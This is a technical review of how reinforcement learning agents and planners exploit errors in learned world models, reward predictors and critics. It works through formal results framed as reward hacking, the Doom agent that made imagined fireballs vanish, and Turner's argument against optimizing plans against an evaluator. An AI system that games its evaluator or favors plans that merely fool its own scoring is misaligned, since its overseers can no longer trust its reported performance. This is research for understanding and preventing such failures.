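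This definition compares two sets of dynamics under one reward function. It adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which compares two reward functions, such as the designer's goal and a substitute for it, in one environment. A learned reward predictor is such a substitute, so its errors count as reward hacking. If wrong dynamics rank policy A above policy B, one can construct a wrong reward function that does the same in the real environment by rewarding whatever A does more often than B. The reverse isn't always possible. If two policies each press a different button forever and the reward depends on nothing but the button, only a wrong reward function can reverse their order.

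The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and all those slightly different from it. A model is exploitable on such a set unless its imagined returns rank all the policies in the same order as the realized returns, or are the same for every policy. The proof compares the gradients of the two returns. If they point in the same direction everywhere, the rankings are identical. Otherwise, one return rises while the other falls in some direction, so the two returns rank a pair of policies a small step apart in that direction in opposite orders. The theorem still holds if the set includes only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, so it also applies to well-trained actors.

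For reward functions, choosing from a short list of policies avoids the problem, apart from degenerate cases. For any finite list, there is a substitute reward function that ranks some unequal policies as equal without reversing the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that learned dynamics have no such guarantee. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward at every step, one never does, and one earns it in only one of the states. These policies rank in the same order under all possible dynamics, so no model can make any two of them equal. But no model can reverse their order either. The counterexample therefore disproves the guarantee without showing that exploitation is common on short lists. When a list is safe remains an open question.

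A weaker definition gives a more useful result. Call a model ε-exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies whose returns differ by more than ε both in the model and in reality. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that after any action the model assigns at most a fraction δ of the probability to the wrong next states. Then the model is not ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

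H = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

DreamerV3 uses a discount of 0.997, so its effective horizon and highest possible return are both 333. To rule out reversals larger than a tenth of that return, δ would have to be at most about 0.0003. No better guarantee is possible from δ alone, because a two-state example reaches the limit.

Most models are less exploitable than this worst case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the limit with the largest reversals found in small examples where the highest possible return is 10. A model with δ = 0.64 had a largest reversal of 4.35, against a limit of 8.5, while one with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of only 0.66, against a limit of 8.8. The more accurate model was more exploitable, so the size of a model's errors is a poor guide to how much an actor can gain from them.

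### Whether training finds such a pair

These theorems show that inverted pairs exist, but they don't show how often training moves from the better policy to the worse one. The two policies in the proof may be almost identical, and training may never produce policies close to them. The theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas part of Dreamer's latent state is continuous.

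The proof also requires only that some direction be harmful, and gradient ascent may not follow it. If the gradients of the imagined and realized returns are 60 degrees apart, for example, a small step along the imagined gradient raises both returns. Whether training does harm can also depend on where the actor starts. In the one-step example, the faulty model leads every actor to θ = −0.36. Training therefore raises the realized return from −0.9 to −0.38 for an actor that starts at θ = 0, but lowers it from −0.25 to −0.38 for one that starts at θ = −0.5.

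Optimization nevertheless tends to favor policies whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose that 100 policies are equally good, and that the model's estimates of their returns contain independent random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 policies, it is too high by about 3.2. Errors in a real model are not independent, but the bias remains, and more search finds larger overestimates.

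Large errors are most likely where the model has seen little data. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) treats exploitation as essentially unavoidable in theory but concentrated in practice where the model is uncertain. An actor that changes its behavior tends to enter such regions. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly notes that when policies are trained in a fixed video model, the model fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits.

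### Dynamics: the Doom agent

The best-known agent to exploit learned dynamics is the one Ha and Schmidhuber trained on the video game Doom. Monsters across the room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average of 750 over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games with random actions and trained two networks on them. One compresses each image into 64 numbers, and the other predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. The controller, a single linear layer with 1,088 parameters, receives the compressed image and the prediction network's memory. They used an evolution strategy to train it entirely inside the learned model to survive as long as possible.

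In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from shooting at all in some games. If a fireball started to form, the controller's movements made it vanish, which is impossible in the real game. They give two reasons for such failures. The controller usually visits states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. It also receives the model's memory as input, which makes it easier to find actions that manipulate that memory. The same is true of Dreamer's actor, because its latent state includes the dynamics network's memory.

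The prediction network outputs a probability distribution over next states, and a setting called temperature controls how random the samples are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived and the variation between games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
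|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | not tested | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random actions in the real game. Higher temperatures made the model more random and harder to exploit. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored better in the game than in the model. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controller learned less.

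The result at 0.10 is not a clear case of exploitation. At that temperature, the monsters failed to shoot no matter what the controller did, because the model never switched to the outcome in which a fireball forms. If all policies survive about equally long, training has no useful signal for choosing among them, rather than a signal that favors the wrong one. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation because they depended on how the controller moved.

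An evolution strategy trained this small controller, so the case also shows that exploitation requires neither derivatives nor a large actor. The model doesn't have to be a neural network either. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists the Doom agent alongside agents that exploited hand-written simulators. All of these agents had correct objectives but exploited errors in the simulated world. In one hand-written simulator, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to ride on top of boxes and to push ramps out through the walls of the play area.

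Errors in the dynamics can make a good policy look bad as well as make a bad one look good. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) gives an example of each by running the same actions in the model and in the real environment. In one test, an imagined two-legged walker fell over while the real one kept walking, an error that could discourage an actor from a good way of walking. In the survival game Crafter, lava appeared in the real game from the second step but never in the imagined one, so an actor trained in the model could walk into it.

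### The reward predictor: values for unfamiliar states

Even with perfect dynamics, an actor can go wrong if the reward predictor overrates some states. Hafner and colleagues noticed that at the start of training, DreamerV3's randomly initialized reward predictor and critic could predict large rewards, which delayed learning. They solved this by initializing the output weights of both networks to zero.

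The predictions could be so large because of how the networks are designed. DreamerV3's reward predictor assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, from about −485 million to +485 million, and outputs their probability-weighted average. With random weights, the probabilities are slightly uneven. If the highest value gets one millionth more probability than the lowest, this adds about 485 to the predicted reward. Starting with zero weights makes all the values equally likely, so the positive and negative ones cancel and the first predictions are 0.

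Hafner and colleagues report that learning was slower, but not that the actor settled on the spurious rewards. Such errors fade as the reward predictor learns from real rewards. Latent states that are rare or absent in the recorded data pose a more lasting danger.

Timor and colleagues prove that random noise in the predicted rewards averages out over many imagined trajectories if it has a mean of zero and is independent from step to step. REINFORCE then still gives the right gradient on average, with more variance. But a trained reward predictor makes the same error each time the actor visits the same latent state. Timor and colleagues show that such a systematic error generally shifts the average gradient, and that more trajectories don't remove the shift. An error that is the same everywhere, however, has no effect if all episodes have the same length. If the actor can prolong an episode,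 even a constant overestimate of 0.1 per step rewards it for doing so.

Errors in the dynamics make the reward predictor's task harder, because they produce states that never occur in reality. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a simple game in which a spaceship shoots at targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, an ordinary hit adds 10 and a bullseye adds 20. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a patch of the previous image that is too small to show everything the prediction depends on, so after a hit the model can generate an image that is impossible in the real game.

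Real data cannot show what reward such an image should get, so even a reward function that is perfect for all real states could give it any value. The best value for planning would be 20, the reward for the bullseye that the faulty image stands for. Talvitie's error bound compares the predicted reward for each imagined state with the real reward at the same step, when the same actions are taken in the model and in the environment. A wrong state is therefore harmless if the rewards predicted for it and for the states that follow are correct. The bound assumes deterministic dynamics and actions chosen without regard to the state, so it does not directly cover an actor.

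Clear cases in which a trained actor exploited the reward predictor alone are hard to find. Byravan and colleagues found that their robot arm's actor exploited errors in the dynamics, rewards and values, but they did not separate the three. Talvitie reports that ordinary reward models, and even perfect reward functions, can cause catastrophic failures when combined with flawed dynamics, but the agent in those experiments was a planner rather than a trained actor.

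Some researchers take precautions against such exploitation. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a network that steers a robot trains on imagined trajectories and receives a reward at every step where a classifier judges the task solved. The network could therefore collect more reward by keeping the robot in a state that the classifier accepts. To prevent this, the trajectory ends once the classifier's confidence in success exceeds 90%. For another world model, the researchers trained no reward predictor because they judged the model too inaccurate for optimizing a policy.

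Rewards learned from human judgments could make exploitation worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe an imagined maze in which one route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a legitimate route takes seven. People asked which route is better for the task may choose the shorter one. A reward predictor trained on their answers would then favor behavior that exploits errors in the dynamics.

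### How much each error can change the return

Timor and colleagues' limit on the gap between imagined and realized return makes it possible to compare errors in the reward predictor and the dynamics. Let ε_r be the largest error in the predicted reward and ε_f the largest error in the predicted next state. Then

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_r/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)ε_f / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

L_f and L_π are the magnification factors defined earlier, known as Lipschitz constants, and L_r is the same factor for the reward. With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and L_r = L_π = 1, the limit is

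10ε_r + 180ε_f

The 10 is 1/(1 − γ), and the 180 is larger because state errors accumulate. If the imagined state is off by some amount, the policy may change the action by the same amount, and the dynamics multiply the sum of the two errors by 0.5. The old error therefore carries over in full, and each step adds another ε_f. After t steps the state is off by up to tε_f and the reward by up to 2tε_f, because the reward depends on both the state and the action. The discounted sum of these reward errors is at most 180ε_f.

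This factor is very sensitive to L_f. It falls to 64 if L_f is 0.4 and rises to 1,800 if L_f is 0.55. The formula gives no limit if L_f is above about 0.556.

Timor and colleagues tested the limit on linear systems with quadratic rewards and on synthetic systems. In the median case, it was about 29 times the true gap for the linear systems and about 286 times for the synthetic ones. But in both groups, the largest gap reached 99.9% of the limit. The limit is therefore far too pessimistic for most models, but it cannot be tightened without further assumptions.

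The dynamics model also learned more slowly than the reward predictor in one of their experiments, which used randomly generated networks as the environment. Ten times as much data reduced the squared reward error by a factor of about 9, but the squared dynamics error only by a factor of 1.3. One likely reason is that the reward is a single number, whereas the next state has many dimensions. These are average errors on data like the training data. The limit uses the worst error anywhere, which is more relevant here because training pushes the actor toward overestimates.

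A limit on the gap between imagined and realized return also limits how much damage exploitation can do. If every policy's imagined return is within B of its realized return, then whenever imagined return rises by more than 2B, realized return must rise too. In the example above, errors of 0.01 in both parts give B = 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9, so imagined return would have to rise by more than 3.8 to guarantee any improvement. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is only 10.

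### The critic: most of the return

These results apply to complete returns, which an agent would obtain by running its model indefinitely. DreamerV3 imagines 15 rewards and uses the critic to estimate the rest. In the earlier example with a constant reward and a discount of 0.99, the critic supplied about 90% of the lambda-return. DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 raises this share to about 97% if λ is 0.95. In a plain 15-step return with a reward of 1 at every step, the imagined rewards contribute 14.7 to a total of 333, and the critic contributes 319, or 96%.

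The critic's overestimates change what the actor learns only if they are larger for some states than for others, but the effect can then be large. In this example, the actor would give up all 15 rewards to reach a state that the critic overestimates by more than 15.4. That threshold is less than 5% of the state's true value.

As the actor learns to reach the overvalued state, more imagined trajectories pass through it, and the critic learns from the rewards that follow. This should correct the error, but the correction can be slow because the critic's targets contain its own estimates for later states. If the state and all those that follow it are overvalued by 20, the 15-step target for the state is still too high by 0.956 × 20, or about 19. The critic would have to refit its targets fully about 15 times to halve the error. In the meantime, the targets for earlier states also rise because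 those states lead to the overvalued one, so the actor learns to head for it from farther away.

The correction also depends on the imagined trajectory continuing past the overvalued state. The last state of a trajectory gets no correction, because no predicted reward follows it. In DreamerV3, the target for that state is the critic's own estimate.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a serious failure in agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and imagine short trajectories from the recorded states. Some states can appear only at the last imagined step, whatever the actor does. The critic is never trained on the values of these states, but its targets for earlier states depend on its estimates of them. The actor favors actions that lead to the states the critic overestimates most, and the overestimates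 spread to earlier states.

Sims and colleagues tested whether errors in the dynamics were to blame by replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones. Existing methods then failed completely on most tasks, although the agents should have improved if model errors had been the only problem. These methods normally penalize the actor for entering states where the model is uncertain, and the penalty disappears when the dynamics are perfect. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalty had mainly been keeping the actor away from states with untrained values.

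Other evidence suggests that the critic is the source of the problem. During training with learned dynamics and no penalty, the critic's value estimates grew exponentially. Explaining those values would have required predicted rewards of around 100 million, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. In a small test environment, correcting the critic only at the states that appear last fixed the problem. Sims and colleagues also observed that agents seemed to seek out these states.

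Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, point out that a faulty dynamics model can generate states the agent rarely or never reaches, so the critic has little or no training on them. The critic's values for these states are arbitrary, and they mislead the agent when it uses them to update the values of real states. They compared four versions of Dyna in an environment designed to test this. The three versions that moved values of real states toward those of simulated states failed when the model was imperfect. The fourth, which simulated backward from real states and used only the values of those real states, succeeded. They found the same pattern on three standard tasks. These agents learned action values without a separate actor, but a Dreamer actor trained on values of impossible states could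 be misled in the same way.

Dreamer agents that keep collecting data have some protection, because they can start new imagined trajectories from any overvalued state the actor reaches in the real environment. DreamerV3 also trains its critic on recorded sequences with real rewards, though it gives them less weight than imagined ones. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's actor and critic on imagined trajectories from a fixed set of recordings, which meets the conditions Sims and colleagues describe. However, Dreamer 4's behavioral prior makes states far from the recordings less likely to appear.

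## Whether a trained actor exploits model errors less than a planner

Errors in the dynamics, reward predictor and critic can mislead both a decision-time planner and a trained actor, because both favor behavior with a high imagined return. A planner searches for the best action sequence from one state, whereas actor training searches for one set of weights that works well in many states. There are arguments that this difference makes actors exploit these errors less and arguments that it makes them exploit the errors more, but few experiments test this directly.

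### Amortization is not the same as using gradients

The table gives an example of each combination of actor or planner with scores or gradients.

| | Scores from the model | Gradients through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained actor | DreamerV3 | First Dreamer |
| Decision-time planner | PlaNet | Dream-MPC |

Dream-MPC (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) is the planner in the fourth cell. At each real step, the agent runs a policy network in the model to get five action sequences, improves each one by gradient ascent on its predicted return, and takes the first action of the best one. The main version makes a single gradient step over a horizon of three, which takes 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner it replaces. Dream-MPC is a hybrid because it starts from a trained policy. Grad-MPC, an older planner, is a purer example of that cell because it starts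 from random action sequences.

The columns differ in whether errors in the model's gradients can mislead the agent directly, and the rows differ in whether the agent runs a separate search for each state. The arguments about amortization concern only the difference between rows.

### Why an actor might exploit less

The earlier example of 1,000 equally good policies, whose estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, also applies to a planner that compares 1,000 plans for one state. On average, the highest estimate is about 3.2 too high.

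Now suppose training compares 1,000 equally good policies by their average estimated return over 100 states. If the errors are also independent between states, they partly cancel, and each policy's average has an error with a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. The highest average is then only about 0.32 too high, because a policy would need overestimates in many states at once to stand out.

This protection weakens if states share errors. Suppose a quarter of the error's variance comes from a part that is the same in every state for a given policy. The standard deviation of the average is then √(0.25 + 0.75/100), or about 0.51, and the highest average is about 1.6 too high. Averaging over more states barely helps. A world model could easily make such errors. For example, if it lets a robot's foot slide without friction, it probably does so wherever the robot stands, so a policy that relies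 on sliding looks good everywhere.

The calculation also assumes that training can choose among only 1,000 policies. A network flexible enough to pick the best of 1,000 plans separately for each of the 100 states has 1,000¹⁰⁰ policies to choose from, and its estimates are again 3.2 too high. If the network instead picks one plan for each of ten groups of ten states, its estimates are about 1.0 too high.

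Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, measured how closely policy networks trained with soft actor-critic on simulated robots fit individual states. They took a network's output at 100 random states and improved it by gradient ascent on the critic's estimate plus the usual bonus for randomness. The improvement, called the amortization gap, was small relative to the objective, which suggests that averaging over states gave the networks little protection against the critic's errors. A broader search might still have found distant actions that the critic overrated much more.

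Averaging suppresses real differences between plans as well as errors. Suppose the true returns vary as much as the errors and are just as independent. The planner's choice then scores about 4.6 above the average plan, of which 2.3 is real and 2.3 is error. The best of the 1,000 policies scores only 0.46 above the average policy, and again half of that is real. The planner's error and its real gain are therefore both ten times larger. A plan's score can thus be greatly inflated without model exploitation, which requires a loss of realized return.

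### Why an actor might exploit more

An actor has many chances to come across a model error because it trains on so much imagined experience. DreamerV2's actor, for example, trained on 468 billion imagined states in a single Atari run. But a planner can generate even more imagined steps per decision. With the settings that Spieler and Behnke used, PlaNet evaluates 1,000 sequences of 12 steps in each of ten rounds, or 120,000 imagined steps per decision, compared with about 7,500 for the training of the first Dreamer's actor.

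The planner therefore searches more per decision but does not keep the results. The actor's weights accumulate results from the whole training run, so a model error too rare to turn up in one search may still influence the actor after millions of updates. However, agents that keep collecting data also keep correcting their models as the actor trains.

An actor also repeats a mistake in similar states until more training changes its weights. A planner searches afresh each time, although the same faulty model may lead it to the same faulty plan. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often this happens. The paper reports three runs of a gradient-based planner, H-JEPA, on the same 50 tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. The world model was frozen, and only the random starting points of the search differed. The planner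 solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, but it solved 92% at least once, and its success varied between runs on 48%. Many of its failures were therefore not inevitable results of the model's errors.

The third argument is that an actor cannot replan after a surprise. It can react to the new state, but only with a response it learned beforehand, perhaps from quite different states, whereas a planner can search from the new state.

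Replanning may not help much, though. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares a cross-entropy planner that observes the real outcome after every step with one that receives only the first observation and plans from its own predictions. With five-step rollouts, real observations raised the success rate only from 23% to 30%. Without new observations, extending the rollouts to thirty steps raised it from 23% to 36%. Feedback corrects the current state, but progress toward a distant target is still hard to estimate from a five-step rollout.

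Replanning more often can lower a planner's success rate. In a block-pushing task in *LePlanner*, a cross-entropy planner succeeded 34% of the time when it replanned after each group of actions, and 90% when it carried out five groups before replanning. The cause may be the objective rather than the model. If a plan only has to reach the goal by its last step, each new plan postpones the deadline. *LePlanner* describes this problem in trained controllers and calls it procrastination.

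### Experiments that compare only scores

Hafner and colleagues compared PlaNet with a critic-free Dreamer, but the two agents differed in two ways at once: Dreamer trained an actor using derivatives, while PlaNet planned using the scores of candidate action sequences. Each agent also collected its own data, so their world models had the same design but different errors. One could not tell from scores in the real environment alone whether one agent exploited model errors more and made up for it in some other way.

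Spieler and Behnke covered more of the grid on four control tasks with camera images. The table gives mean scores over three training runs.

| Agent | Acrobot | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet (planner, scores) | 7 | 535 | 1 | 228 |
| Grad-MPC (planner, gradients) | 7 | 438 | 3 | 382 |
| Dreamer (actor, gradients) | 134 | 751 | 182 | 575 |
| Dream-MPC added to Dreamer | 147 | 836 | 298 | 632 |

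PlaNet and Grad-MPC are the closest comparison, because both improve 1,000 random 12-step sequences over ten rounds. They average 193 and 208, so using gradients made little overall difference to the planner. Dreamer averages 411, but it also has a critic, which those two planners lack. Adding Dream-MPC to Dreamer raised the average to 478, whereas the extra search at decision time would probably have lowered it if exploitation were severe. However, the agent also planned during training, so better data may explain part of the improvement.

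Koul, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Dream and Search to Control*, used search only to choose Dreamer's exploratory actions. In the simpler version, the agent samples 100 actions from its policy and 50 at random, follows each with ten imagined steps under the policy, and picks the one with the highest estimated return. The other version builds a search tree with 50 simulations. On 20 control tasks with direct measurements of the robot's state, both versions learned from less data than Dreamer on average, and the simpler search usually did as well as the tree.

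On the hopper tasks, both searches learned more slowly than Dreamer at first and then overtook it. Koul and colleagues suggest that early errors in the predicted rewards and values may have accumulated during the search. If so, the planner exploited those errors, and the disappointing results entered the training data and helped to correct the predictions. But they did not compare predicted returns with real ones, so this explanation is a guess.

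The most closely matched comparisons of actors and planners come from agents that contain both, because researchers can switch off the planner without changing the networks. TD-MPC2 trains a policy network to choose actions that its critic scores highly, but acts using a sampling planner that looks three steps ahead. BMPC is a variant whose policy network learns to imitate the planner. Spieler and Behnke tested trained TD-MPC2 and BMPC agents on eight tasks from each of three benchmarks.

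| Benchmark | TD-MPC2, planner | TD-MPC2, policy only | BMPC, planner | BMPC, policy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 657 | 367 | 711 | 706 |
| HumanoidBench | 761 | 224 | 769 | 428 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

TD-MPC2's planner did much better than its policy on all three benchmarks. The planner gained more from adapting its actions to the current state than it lost by exploiting model errors. A single reaching task with scores in the thousands dominates the HumanoidBench averages, but the planner also outscored the policy on the other seven tasks.

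On Meta-World, by contrast, BMPC's policy beat the planner it had learned to imitate. This would be expected if learning from many plans averaged out their individual errors, but the evidence is thin. The reported figures suggest that each trained agent solved a given task either every time or never, so the comparison is between 20 successful agents out of 24 for the policy and 14 for the planner. None of these scores shows how much return the planner or the policy had predicted.

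### Experiments that compare predictions with outcomes

Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating exploitation. They saved the simulated robot's physical state at 720 points in the maze, fixed the current subgoal, and let H-JEPA's planner improve its plan for up to 90 gradient steps. From each saved state, they carried out both the final plan and plans from earlier in the search, and measured how far from the subgoal the robot ended. The plans they compared therefore had the same model and starting state.

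The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first ten gradient steps, then barely changed, measuring 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error fell throughout. Optimism, the real error minus the predicted error, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7. By the end, the planner predicted an error of about 7 when the real error was about 23.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues compared plans from three sources at 300 saved states, with eight plans from each source. The first was the gradient planner. The second was the training data, from which they took action sequences recorded in similar states. The third was a proposal network trained on recorded trajectories to generate actions leading from a state to a given goal.

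| Source of plans | Average optimism | Correlation of predicted and real ranking | Real error of the plan the model picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient planner | 17.4 | −0.03 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 1.9 | 0.41 | 30.1 |
| Proposal network | 1.2 | 0.28 | 23.0 |

The same model gave informative rankings of recorded and proposed plans, but its rankings of the planner's results were no better than chance. Liu and colleagues explain this by writing the predicted cost of a plan as its true cost minus the optimism ε. The direction of each gradient step is then

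−∇C_pred = −∇C_true + ∇ε

The first term improves the plan, and the second increases how much the model overestimates the plan's value. Choosing from a fixed list of plans requires less accuracy from the model, because an error that all the plans share does not change their ranking.

The proposal network is an amortized policy, and its plans had about a fourteenth of the planner's optimism. But this does not show that a Dreamer actor would do as well. The network learned from recorded actions and the states they led to. Training never rewarded it for a favorable prediction, so it could not have learned to exploit the model's errors. A fair test would train an actor on the model's predictions and run it from the same saved states.

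Exploiting model errors also hurt the planner's results surprisingly little in this test. Its optimism was 16 points higher than the proposal network's, but the real error of the plan selected using the model was only 1.3 points higher.

Marino and colleagues compared two policy optimizers that learned by maximizing estimates from a critic rather than a world model. One was an ordinary policy network. The other started with a guess at each state and revised it five times, using the gradient of the critic's estimate. Both networks had the same architecture, apart from the inputs and outputs needed for the revisions. With the standard settings, the critic overestimated values more when it trained with the iterative optimizer. Optimizing harder for each state thus made exploitation worse, as the averaging argument predicts.

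Part of the effect comes from a feedback loop in which a critic's overestimates raise its later targets. A planner used only after training has no such loop. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) warns that ordinary policy networks can also over-optimize the critic early in training, and that iterative ones worsen the problem. Yet in Marino and colleagues' experiments, the iterative optimizer performed at least as well as the ordinary one on every task. They also found that a larger penalty on uncertain values reduced the overestimation.

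Combining an actor with a planner can introduce new errors. In TD-MPC2, the planner collects the data, but the critic estimates the returns of the policy network, which may choose quite different actions. The critic must then estimate values for actions that are rare in the data. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports that TD-MPC2 persistently overestimates values on complex walking and running tasks. On a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions, Spieler and Behnke found a smaller error in TD-MPC2, which began as an overestimate and ended as an underestimate. BMPC's errors were smaller still, presumably because its policy stays closer to the planner's actions.

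They also trained TD-MPC2 on this task without its planner. Its value estimates were fairly accurate for its own behavior, but the dog ran poorly. When they tested its critic on the much better runs from BMPC's policy, it gave every run almost the same value, which was far too low. An actor can therefore avoid overestimation because it has never found good behavior.

Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns for Dream-MPC combined with Dreamer on the acrobot task and found only small differences. They think the short horizon and constant replanning may explain this. The result cannot show which of the three methods exploits the model least without the same measurement for Dreamer's actor alone and for PlaNet.

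### Planners that start from a learned policy

A hybrid can use the policy to keep the search among familiar actions and the planner to adapt those actions to the current state. In *CriticJEPA*, the proposal network generates many plans and the frozen model picks the best. On the maze tasks, using three separately trained models, a single proposal succeeded 45% of the time and H-JEPA's full gradient search succeeded 68% of the time. Picking from a pool of proposals succeeded 79% of the time, and improving each proposal with five gradient steps before picking raised this to 89%. A penalty kept the improved plans close to the original proposals.

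More gradient steps did not help further. With one of the models, success rose from 84% with no steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. A short search therefore found most of the real improvements before optimism began to reduce success. A planner that exploits its model's errors can still be the better choice. H-JEPA beat the single proposal in the maze despite being far more optimistic. But when the task was to move cubes with a robot arm, the single proposal succeeded every time and H-JEPA only about half the time.

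Dream-MPC depends just as heavily on its starting point. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to run, the version based on BMPC scored 531. When Spieler and Behnke replaced the policy's five action sequences with 512 random ones and allowed five gradient steps, the score fell to 7. A random search over 24 action dimensions may fail to find any way of running, so the drop need not come from exploiting model errors.

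*Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that corrects a robot's policy during use by sampling actions around the one the policy suggests. The sampling range has to be wide enough to contain a correction, but implausible actions cause model errors that the planner can exploit. Sampling near the policy reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it.

Other hybrids learn how to search. RP1, the agent in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, has a network that revises a whole plan several times, using the predicted value of the plan's last state and the gradient of that value. It needs 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for a cross-entropy planner. The network is trained to minimize the predicted cost of the final plan, so it can learn to rely less on the gradient when following it doesn't improve the prediction, but this training doesn't teach it which predictions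 are wrong.

RP1's results also show why a planner's low score is weak evidence that it exploits model errors. On a navigation task with a distant goal, cross-entropy search succeeded 13% of the time when it minimized the distance to the goal in latent space, and 73% of the time when it used a learned critic instead, with the same model. Most of the failures in the first case therefore came from a poor measure of progress.

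### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), machine learning researcher Beren Millidge drew a general distinction between direct and amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer, such as a planner, solves each problem as it arises. An amortized optimizer, such as a trained actor, learns a mapping from problems to solutions and applies it to new problems. More computation makes a direct optimizer stronger on the current problem, whereas an amortized optimizer is limited by its training data and how well it generalizes.

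If this is right, an amortized optimizer should be less likely to find strange solutions that exploit a model's errors, because it mostly reproduces the kinds of solutions it has learned. The proposal network in *CriticJEPA* fits this description well, but Dreamer's actor does not, because it isn't trained on example solutions. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* classifies the stochastic value gradient methods as fully amortized with a loss based on the objective, which means that the network trains on the score of its own output. Such a network can discover strange solutions during training and then reproduce them with little computation. Dreamer 4 lies in between, since it maximizes imagined return but is also penalized for departing from recorded human play.

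Exploitation therefore depends on how much an action was optimized against the model, whether during training or at decision time. Millidge's distinction still helps predict what happens after training, because a planner can use more computing time to find more of the model's errors, while an ordinary policy network cannot use the extra time.

### Searching for what an evaluator rates highly

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in several 2022 essays, including *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. If an agent proposes plans to get the highest possible score from an evaluator, it will favor plans that the evaluator badly overrates. The evaluator would have to be reliable for every plan the agent could find, and a more capable agent can find more plans. Turner recommends avoiding such designs. He argues that an agent that cares about the outcome itself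 has reason to avoid plans that merely fool its own evaluation.

H-JEPA's planner behaved much as this argument predicts. The model could rank ordinary plans, but its rankings were useless for plans the planner had optimized against it. Results were better with a pool of proposals, which also fits Turner's view that one can safely use an evaluator to compare a few sensible plans without searching for whatever it rates highest.

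One reply is that the difference is only a matter of degree, because any choice based on imperfect scores favors overrated options. In the example with independent errors, even the highest-scoring of 10 equally good plans is overrated by 1.5 on average. Comparing fewer plans reduces this error but does not remove it. How sensible the plans are probably matters more than how many are compared, because models make their worst errors on unfamiliar actions.

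One could also reply that an evaluator doesn't have to be reliable for every plan. TD-MPC2's planner searches for highly rated plans at every step, and it still far outperforms its own policy network. But Turner's argument concerns agents much more capable than these planners, and success with 9,216 model evaluations per decision is weak evidence that a far stronger search would also succeed.

Replacing the planner with an actor does not answer Turner's objection either. Dreamer's actor does not use the critic or reward predictor when it acts, so it cannot search for new errors in them then. But training adjusts the actor's weights toward whatever those networks rate highly, which is the same kind of search done earlier. Whether the trained actor has high ratings or the outcomes themselves as its goal is a separate question.

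## Measuring the gap between imagined and realized returns

Most comparisons of actors and planners report only real scores, which do not show how much return the agent had predicted. The direct measurement is the gap between the two returns:

gap(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

The gap is Ĵ(π) − J(π), where Ĵ(π) is the imagined return of a policy π and J(π) is its realized return, both averaged over the same start states. A positive gap means the learned world model and critic overestimate the policy's return. The upper bound Timor and colleagues derived is usually far too loose to replace measuring the gap.

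### Making the two returns comparable

The agent's weights have to stay frozen during the measurement, since further training would change the policy or the model. The actor first runs in the real environment, and the experimenter picks start states at random from the recorded episodes. The encoder turns the observations up to each start state into a latent state, and the actor continues from there inside the model. The real and imagined runs need the same number of steps, discount and amount of randomness in the actions. In a simulator, the experimenter can also restore each start state and run the actor from it several times, which gives a better estimate of the realized return than a single recording.

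Returns vary from episode to episode. If their standard deviation is 50, the standard error of the average return is about 16 over 10 episodes and 5 over 100.

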